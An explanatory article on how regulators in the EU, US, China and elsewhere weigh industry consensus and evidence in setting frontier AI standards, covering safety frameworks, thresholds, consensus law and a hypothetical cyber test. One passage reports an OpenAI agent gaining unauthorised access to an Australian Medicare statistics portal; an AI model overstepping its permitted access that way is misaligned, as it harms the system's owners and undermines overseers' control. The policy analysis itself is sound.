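# How regulators weigh industry consensus and evidence when setting frontier AI standards

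## Who sets frontier AI standards and who tries to shape them

Frontier AI standards specify how companies should test, secure and release the most capable AI models. Legislatures, public agencies, standards bodies and the companies themselves all write them. Violating some standards can result in a fine, while others carry no penalty. Few governments could write good standards without learning from the companies they plan to regulate, because a small number of companies build the models, run most of the tests and employ many of the people who can interpret the results.

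### Frontier models, evaluations and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. As *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) points out, the models that fit this definition change over time. Because a legal threshold has to be fixed, legislators have mostly based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. California's stricter duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff.

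Compute measures what went into a model, but finding out what the model can do requires an evaluation, a test of its abilities, tendencies or safeguards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent evaluation called DualChem. Scale AI, a company that builds testing infrastructure, developed it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing unit. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions, on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, whose answers could help someone make either a useful material or a harmful one. It is meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly; the best reached about 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still usually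 answered it. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Developers need a threshold to decide whether a score, such as 67%, means a model is too dangerous to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's policy forbids deploying a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

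The natural test for such a threshold is an uplift trial, in which researchers give one group of novices the model and another group ordinary resources, then compare how far each group gets. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. Even with good trial results, someone has to decide how much help counts as "meaningful", and under these policies the developer decides.

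A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and METR found twelve in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting a model's development. xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it considered risk assessment methods still immature.

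### Four kinds of document that people call standards

- A technical standard specifies how to do or test something. Committees at a standards body write it, often with company engineers among their members, and it binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. A European harmonised standard has an extra effect: authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law, unless someone shows otherwise.
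- A code of practice translates a law's general duties into concrete steps. Following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act.
- Official guidance is advice from a public agency. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate uplift. No developer will have to follow it.
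- A binding rule is a statute or regulation with a penalty behind it, such as the AI Act or California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

A benchmark such as DualChem is not a standard of any kind until one of these documents requires or recommends it.

States can make commitments that companies write for themselves legally enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, and Kodama and Chen note that a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Pledges such as the "Paris call" of November 2026 are looser. In that pledge, six governments and ten AI companies agreed to develop and adhere to common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has settled how to enforce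 the agreement.

### What each public body can do

The European Commission's AI Office is a full regulator. The AI Act's safety duties apply to every company that has trained a model above the EU's compute threshold and deploys it in the EU, unless the Office grants a waiver. Signatories of the Code must report serious incidents to the Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within longer periods for other harms. The Office can also request information, and access to a model to evaluate it. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that enforcement would start in August 2026.

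In the United States, CAISI, the federal body that specialises in testing, has no comparable power. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. It lists no power to order, fine or block. The page also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a neutral laboratory.

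CAISI's place in the government is also unsettled. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described an informal arrangement under which its officials report to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others hoped the move would give it more prominence and perhaps more money.

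The Commerce Department itself has stronger powers because it administers export controls. In June 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Such a directive can stop access to a model overnight, but it gives other developers no specification to meet. The executive order on advanced AI from the same month only invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend next steps, and its remit includes standards, according to TechRadar's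 *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

States therefore impose the standing legal duties written for frontier developers. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks.

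The UK AI Security Institute is closer to CAISI than to the AI Office. It tests and advises, and has worked jointly with CAISI. Britain has no frontier AI statute for it to enforce, and the law firm TLT (2026) says British policymakers still prefer practical tools and risk frameworks to prescriptive rules for AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Australian government proposals of November 2026 that would divide the work more explicitly. A new regulator would enforce mandatory duties with significant penalties, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The government has not yet said which companies the duties would cover or when they would start.

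### Who speaks for industry

Individual developers often go to lawmakers directly. Anthropic, for example, published a model transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. Trade associations represent a wider membership, which can include firms that buy or resell AI but will never train a frontier model, so their position may be a compromise between different interests.

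The Frontier Model Forum is a narrower body, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Membership* page, a firm must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale to join. Its *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum publishes technical reports, comments on government proposals, runs workstreams on safety frameworks and on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, and makes research grants through its AI Safety Fund. It supports standard-setting but is not a formal standards body, and its entry rule excludes the academics and civil society groups it shares information with.

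Three of its founders now want a stronger body. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. The version described in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* has no government oversight, and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

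*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller Chinese account of the same plan by 李, lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents and the accreditation of auditors among the new body's intended functions. It also attributes some of the timing to the White House, which had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The request for an industry consensus therefore came at least partly from the government. Some people in the industry worry that the new body would become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release their models openly.

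### Why regulators need the companies, and why that is a problem

An outsider with an ordinary account can only query the finished product. The EU Code of Practice suggests that a serious evaluator may also need the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, a version with most of the guardrails removed, information about training data and earlier test results, and at least twenty business days before release. For a proprietary model, only the developer can supply these. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often provided versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had all of this access by agreement with the developers.

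Governments may also be unaware of incidents that have already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records that the Australian prime minister made the incident public on 23 September. The government later described the disclosure it had received as inadequate. In its guidelines, the AI Office acknowledges a similar gap in its knowledge and warns companies that stay outside the Code to expect more requests for information, because it will understand less about how they comply.

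Governments can demand documents more easily than expertise. In the DualChem partnership, the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks. FedScoop quotes Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, on the company's skill in building tests. Fenkell added that government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of labour is sensible, but whoever writes the test questions has already influenced what the government can find.

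The difficulty is that the firms with the knowledge also bear the burden of complying with the rule. A duty to let outsiders evaluate a model, for example, takes a developer's time and money and exposes it to findings it does not control. CSIS traces how states have handled this idea. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained such a duty, but it was removed before signature after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Resistance does not always succeed, however, and Illinois kept the duty in a recently approved law.

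Self-interest can also lead a company at the frontier to welcome stricter rules, if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with them. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories could coordinate on safety standards, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of firms that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging". A regulator therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that developers understate every risk, and needs evidence that it can check for itself. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper from the Federation of American Scientists, takes the same position and warns against relying entirely on "institutional faith".

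### The regulator's questions in order

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to require every frontier developer to run an uplift trial with novices before release. Some companies already do this, and an industry body recommends it. The regulator has to work through roughly the following.

1. Does the law require it to use an industry standard, merely permit it to, or leave the choice open?
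2. Do the companies agree on the trial itself, or only on the principle of testing for biological and chemical risks? They may share a method and still dispute the threshold, or what should follow when a model crosses it.
3. Is the body that recommends the trial open, balanced, independent and competent enough to count as more than the voice of its members?
4. What have past trials found, who ran them, and can anyone outside the company check the results?
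5. How much proof is enough to act on, given that a needless rule and a late one both do harm?
6. Should the regulator copy the method into a binding rule, refer to an outside document, endorse it as guidance or settle for an agreement?

Two pressures can change any of these answers. An existing practice has an advantage over a better one that nobody has tried. An agency short of staff, money or time will also find it hard to reject a text that industry has already written.

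## What the law tells a regulator to do with industry standards

Laws differ in how much weight they require a regulator to give an industry standard. The weakest rule lets a regulator read the standard and set it aside. Stronger rules require it to respond to companies that propose a standard, to use the standard or explain why not, or to presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the law. The strongest rule requires the regulator to rely on the standard instead of writing its own. Most authorities that deal with frontier AI are subject to rules near the weak end of this range. The clearest example near the strong end is the US Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers goods such as cribs and garage door openers. It does not cover frontier models, but it contains the most explicit test of when a government should leave a risk to an industry's own standard.

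### When a regulator may consider a standard

Where no statute mentions industry standards, a regulator can treat them like any other information. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have this freedom, though neither can make a standard compulsory. The US Code (text at CustomsMobile) also directs NIST, CAISI's parent, to help develop voluntary, industry-led standards that reduce cyber risks to critical infrastructure. NIST can bring companies together, test their methods and publish the result.

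US agencies that do make binding rules have similar freedom over standards that companies write outside a formal standards body. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the government-wide policy on standards, lets an agency use such a standard if it best meets the agency's needs, but gives it no priority. The agency should consider how effective and suitable the standard is, how close it comes to a voluntary consensus standard, and whether the people affected can obtain it.

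In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may take advice from outside parties but may not delegate its decisions to them unless Congress has clearly authorised it. Under this rule, a regulator could adopt an industry test but could not let an industry body decide, without review, which models pass.

### When it must answer what companies submit

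The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how most US federal agencies make binding rules. An agency publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The agency must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Courts treat a comment as significant if it raises a point that, if true, would cast doubt on the rule or call for a change in it, regardless of how many companies support the comment. The agency has little to answer if fifty companies merely declare their support for industry best practice, but it must respond if one developer reports how often its model broke into a test network and proposes a different threshold on that basis.

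Anyone harmed by the final rule can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a regulator that gave too much weight to what industry planned to do. The US road safety agency had required new cars to have automatic restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly a type that passengers could detach and leave detached. The agency decided that these belts might save few lives and cancelled the whole requirement. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted unlawfully, partly because it never considered requiring airbags alone. The agency could weigh the carmakers' plans, but those plans did not limit the rules it could choose from.

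Under *State Farm*, a rule fails if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence; or
- reached a result too implausible to be a matter of expertise.

The agency must also defend the rule on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply new ones in court. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to commenters who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out.

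Judges are more lenient about technical forecasts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court wrote that a court should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges have become stricter on questions of law, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they decide for themselves what a statute means. A frontier AI agency could therefore expect deference on whether a cyber test predicts real attacks, but much less on whether its statute lets it require the test.

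These duties do not cover everything a government does. Agencies can issue non-binding guidance without inviting comments, and a voluntary testing agreement with a developer is not a rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the comment procedure and from the Administrative Procedure Act's court review. The government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, so the strongest federal measure of that year came from an area of law where the duty to explain decisions is unusually light.

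Anyone, including a company, may petition a US agency to make a rule before the agency proposes one, and an agency that refuses must briefly say why. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that courts can review such a refusal, although they defer heavily to the agency. EU institutions must also give reasons for their legal acts, under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. When EU courts review a complex technical judgement, they look mainly for manifest errors.

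### When it must use the standard or explain why not

U.S. federal agencies have a stronger duty towards voluntary consensus standards, which come from bodies with open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal. Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires all federal agencies to use these bodies' technical standards. The Act's definition of technical standards covers specifications of performance or design and "related management systems practices", so it can include both a test method and the procedures around it.

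The Act describes these standards as a means to carry out policy objectives that the agencies determine. If a consensus body publishes a method for measuring how well a model can hack, an agency that needs such a measurement should start from that method. The agency still decides how much hacking ability the public should tolerate, because that is a question of policy.

An agency can refuse a consensus standard if using it would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but the head of the agency must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget. The Office reads "impractical" broadly enough to include cases where the standard would be less effective at meeting the agency's needs. An agency that thinks a consensus test is too weak can therefore write a stricter one or build on the existing one, provided it explains why.

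The sanction for poorly explaining a departure from a consensus standard is mild, amounting to paperwork and some embarrassment. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) continues a series of reports to the Office, issued every year since 1997, that list where agencies used government-unique standards instead of consensus standards. The larger legal risk is that companies will challenge the final rule under *State Farm* and point to the standard as an alternative the agency failed to consider.

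The Circular expresses no preference between a supplier's own declaration that it meets a standard and certification by a third party, so an agency can adopt an industry's test and still refuse to let developers certify their own compliance. When an agency writes a private standard into a regulation by reference, federal rules require it to summarise the standard and explain how people can obtain it. Trade law also favours performance criteria over design criteria where appropriate. For instance, a rule might limit how often a model's safeguards may fail without prescribing the type of safeguard.

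### When it must presume that followers comply

EU law gives certain standards a presumption of conformity. Under the usual process, set out in Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to draft a standard in support of a law. Committees that normally include company experts write the text. The Commission then assesses it and, if it satisfies the requirements, cites it in the Official Journal.

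From that point the presumption applies to the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can legally ignore the standard, but it then has to show compliance another way. *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (Springlex, 2024) extends this presumption to the duties for general-purpose AI models, including the safety duties for the most capable ones.

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act appeared in October 2026, but frontier developers could not yet use it. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems. These are applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment and medical devices, and their rules are separate from those for frontier models.

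A cited standard has legal effects, so the public has an interest in who wrote it and how. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body drafted it. The AI Act encourages balanced representation of small firms, consumers and other interests in the drafting. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations draft AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

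#### If the standards bodies fail to deliver

The Commission can write its own substitute, called a common specification, but only after it has requested a harmonised standard from the standards bodies. Under Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024), that request must have failed in one of four ways: no body accepted it, the standard missed its deadline, the standard did not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or the standard did not comply with the request. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect one to be published within a reasonable period.

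A common specification carries the same presumption as a harmonised standard, and a provider that departs from it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. But a recital describes common specifications as an exceptional fallback and says the Commission should make allowance for delays caused by technical complexity. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the overlapping parts of its specification.

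The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems because standards, common specifications, other guidance and the national authorities were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The standards organisations had no formal power to suspend the Act, but their delay contributed to the postponement.

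#### What a code of practice gives a developer

Article 55, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows providers of the most capable models to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. The European Commission assesses the other means of compliance that non-signatories such as Meta put forward. The Commission says signatories face a lighter administrative burden, because enforcement focuses on whether they keep to the code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce compliance with fines.

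A code gives no presumption of conformity, as the European Union stated in a recital to the 2026 amendment. The Commission therefore remains freer to conclude that a signatory's case is not good enough. How much this difference matters will depend on enforcement, which has only just begun.

The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's stronger option of approving a code by a formal implementing act and giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. That option was in the version of Article 56 that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, but the Commission never used it for the Code. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* says endorsement gave the Code general validity, which overstates what an adequacy decision does. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the board of member states, and publishes the result.

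The amendment kept another fallback in Article 56. If a code is late or inadequate, the Commission may issue common rules for the same obligations, subject to a committee of member states, but it is not required to. It does not have to make a request to the standards bodies first, as it does for a common specification, so these rules are the quicker way for it to replace an industry-backed text for frontier models.

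### When it must rely on the standard

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has to give way to industry if two conditions hold. GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* contains the rule, section 2056(b). The Commission must rely on a voluntary standard, and may not write its own, whenever:

1. compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury; and
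2. substantial compliance with it is likely.

Congress added this duty in 1981, replacing an elaborate procedure in which the Commission invited outsiders to draft mandatory standards. The Commission must stop a rulemaking it has already begun if it receives a voluntary standard that meets both conditions, according to the text of section 2058 at GovInfo.

Under the first condition, a standard fails if it leaves too much of the risk in place, even if every manufacturer supports it. The second condition requires enough compliance to reduce the risk adequately and in good time, as Congress's conferees explained in 1981, so an excellent standard fails if many firms ignore it. The Commission has generally counted complying products rather than complying manufacturers, so one large firm that stays out can matter more than ten small ones that join.

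The Act also guards against promises that industry doesn't keep. The Commission may rely only on a standard that its authors have finally approved, and must first let consumers and others comment on it. It must then monitor compliance. The standard remains voluntary, but under a further provision in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 15*, a manufacturer that learns its product fails a voluntary standard on which the Commission has relied must report this immediately.

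A regulator that rejects an industry standard also has to justify the rule it issues instead. In 2022 the Commission found the industry's standard for custom window blinds inadequate to prevent children from strangling on the cords, and issued its own rule. The blind makers sued. Although the hazard was real, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023) because the Commission had withheld incident data that the public needed to comment, made errors in its cost-benefit analysis and chosen an arbitrary start date.

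Congress has reversed its usual preference for voluntary standards where it thought the stakes were high enough. For cribs and other durable infant products, section 2056a requires the Commission to issue binding standards that are substantially the same as the voluntary ones, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. The voluntary standard becomes the minimum, and the Commission no longer has to consider whether companies would follow it without being required to.

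Other provisions make revisions to an industry standard binding unless the regulator objects by a deadline. Petrol cans made for sale in the United States since January 2009 must meet a child-resistance standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. If ASTM revises the standard, the revision becomes law unless the Commission objects within 60 days. For garage door openers, the Commission has 30 days to object to a revision by Underwriters Laboratories. Such clauses keep a rule current with little work, but an agency without the staff to study each revision will accept changes it has never properly examined.

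Congress gave Underwriters Laboratories until 1 June 1992 to revise its standard to better protect people from being trapped under garage doors. If it missed that date, the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to begin its own rule and finish it by 31 October. The deadline put pressure on Underwriters Laboratories, whereas the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI gave everyone more time.

### China's state-led committee

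In China the state directs the drafting. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China and the national standards authority. Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei take part in its working groups and help write its texts, but their agreement does not oblige the government to adopt anything. The regulator therefore gets the companies' expertise without having to justify itself to them as a US agency would. Chinese standards can be mandatory or formally recommended, and a recommended standard may still matter a great deal. For example, GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard on the security of generative AI services, describes checks on training data and on models' answers, and gives providers a template for the security assessment that the authorities expect before a public launch.

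### Five developers ask for an official cyber test

Suppose five developers write a cyber test among themselves and agree to use it. Before each release, the model makes 100 attempts to break into a simulated company network. If more than 20 succeed, the developer holds the release until new safeguards bring the number down. A sixth developer, which publishes its models for anyone to download, has not joined the agreement. The five now ask several authorities to make the test official.

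| Authority | Must | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Support voluntary cyber standards in general, but not this one in particular | Try out the test, publish it as guidance or invite others to improve it | Order a developer to run it or punish one that does not |
| A federal agency with power to make rules for frontier models (invented for this example) | Answer the five if they petition for a rule, and answer significant comments if it proposes one | Adopt the test, change the limit of 20 or require an outside tester | Treat the agreement as a sufficient reason, or let the five decide who passes without authority from Congress |
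| The same agency under a law like the Consumer Product Safety Act | Rely on the test if it would adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely, then monitor compliance | Write its own rule if either condition fails | Write its own rule if both conditions hold |
| European Commission, including the AI Office | Assess whether a developer outside the Code that offers the test as evidence has adequate means of compliance | Request a harmonised standard, or encourage a revision of the Code to include the test | Presume compliance from the companies' agreement, or write a common specification before requesting a standard |

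The five could give their test more legal weight without changing its content. If a voluntary consensus body adopted it, the federal agency would have to use it or explain why not. Adoption by that body would not create a presumption of conformity in Europe, where the Commission has to request and cite the standard. In California, each of the five could put the test into its own published framework. SB 53, which also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, would then expose them to a fine for skipping the test, even though no official would have judged its quality.

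The consumer product conditions are the hardest to meet. To judge adequacy, the agency would need to know whether 20 successes against a simulated network correspond to a tolerable danger to real ones, and whether safeguards that lower the score would also stop a determined attacker. Substantial compliance would have to cover nearly every model with the dangerous ability. A crib that meets the standard protects the child who sleeps in it whatever other manufacturers do, but an attacker can choose the one capable model whose developer skipped the test. Even if five of six developers complied and had nearly all the users, the sixth's absence could be enough to let the agency write its own rule.

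## Checking whether companies agree, and on what

The five hypothetical developers with a shared cyber test had agreed on the network, the limit and what to do when a model exceeded it. Real developers have not agreed on that much. Many say they agree on testing, but before a regulator cites their agreement in support of a rule, it has to find out whether they mean the idea of testing or a particular test.

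### What counts as consensus

ISO/IEC Guide 2, the shared vocabulary of the international standards bodies, defines consensus as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue. The people running the process must also try to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity, so a committee can proceed over an objection it has properly considered. That works well when hundreds of firms make a product. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each is arguably an important part of the interests concerned, and one firm may be able to block consensus by sustaining its opposition.

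Unanimity requires every participant to agree, which gives each company a veto. Often the easiest way to win over the last company is to weaken the text.

Companies may share a practice without having agreed on it, since they can copy one another or arrive at the same method separately. A shared practice shows that companies are able to follow it, but they may still oppose a rule that takes away their freedom to stop.

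A joint statement shows only that the signatories accept its wording. In July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies signed a statement about slowing AI development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that such strong consensus was a warning worth heeding. But the signatories called on the US government to support an international effort and did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Employees' signatures also do not commit their employers.

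### A five-step scale

Agreement about a safety practice can reach any of five steps:

1. **Principle.** Companies accept that they should do it, for example that they should test models for dangerous capabilities before release.
2. **Risks covered.** They test for the same dangers.
3. **Test method.** They run the same test under similar enough conditions for others to compare the results.
4. **Threshold.** They accept the same result as the point at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards.
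5. **Consequence.** They accept the same response when a model reaches that point, and the same rule about who decides.

Companies can agree on a later step without agreeing on the earlier ones. For example, they might all promise never to release an unsafe model, and so appear to agree on the consequence, while disagreeing about every fact that would make a model unsafe. A regulator should therefore look for the highest step that companies have reached without skipping any.

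### Where agreement on pre-release testing stops

Developers that have published a frontier safety framework broadly accept the principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes threat modelling, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and attempts to break a model's safeguards as common to many frameworks.

Companies also largely agree on the risks, at least for weapons and hacking. In METR's comparison of twelve company policies, eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks if Cohere's concern with malware counts. Only six treat automated AI research as a threat in its own right, and only two, from Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, list manipulation.

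The companies agree less on how to test. In seven of the twelve policies, the company commits to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, for instance by giving it tools or training it not to refuse. The companies also test at different times. Naver aims to evaluate every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, while Microsoft checks for early signs of dangerous capabilities at least every six months. Google DeepMind repeats its assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tests are private, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a company's threshold.

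The thresholds themselves differ in what they measure. These are the ones that five developers had published for biological and chemical risks by December 2025, according to METR:

| Developer | What crosses the threshold | Compared with | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
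| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | A baseline without generative AI | Development or deployment continues if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| Amazon | Help that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and existing tools | No deployment until safeguards are adequate |
| Meta ("critical") | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | No fixed baseline | Development stops if the company cannot mitigate the risk |
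| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | None | The model fails the criterion for deployment |

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, while Amazon's can rise over time because each capable model that becomes public may count as an existing tool. The next model then has to add more to cross the threshold.

Cyber thresholds have a similar problem. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

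Anterola and colleagues propose converting such thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). The harm that AI adds is the total with the model minus the total without it:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $45 million, an increase of $25 million. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, can count for more than public access through the developer's own servers, because users can remove the safeguards.

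With this method, companies could accept the same limit on added harm even if they kept their own tests. But many of the inputs in the cyber calculation are the researchers' assumptions, and for biology they found too little evidence to calculate a limit. Companies may disagree about biological thresholds partly because nobody yet knows where a good one would be.

Nine of the twelve company policies METR reviewed contain conditions for halting deployment. Company leaders usually decide whether those conditions apply, and at OpenAI they can accept whatever risk remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights and others only for pausing development.

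These comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

A regulator could therefore cite broad agreement among these developers to support a duty to test for biological and cyber risks before release, but not to support a compulsory uplift trial with a particular pass mark.

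### How firm the shared commitments are

Two policies can contain the same element, but one may bind the company much more tightly than the other. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with international standards for managing risk, including ISO 31000 and a standard for medical devices. The frameworks had a similar overall structure, but their thresholds were mostly qualitative, and the companies rarely explained why they had chosen them or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation, by contrast, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

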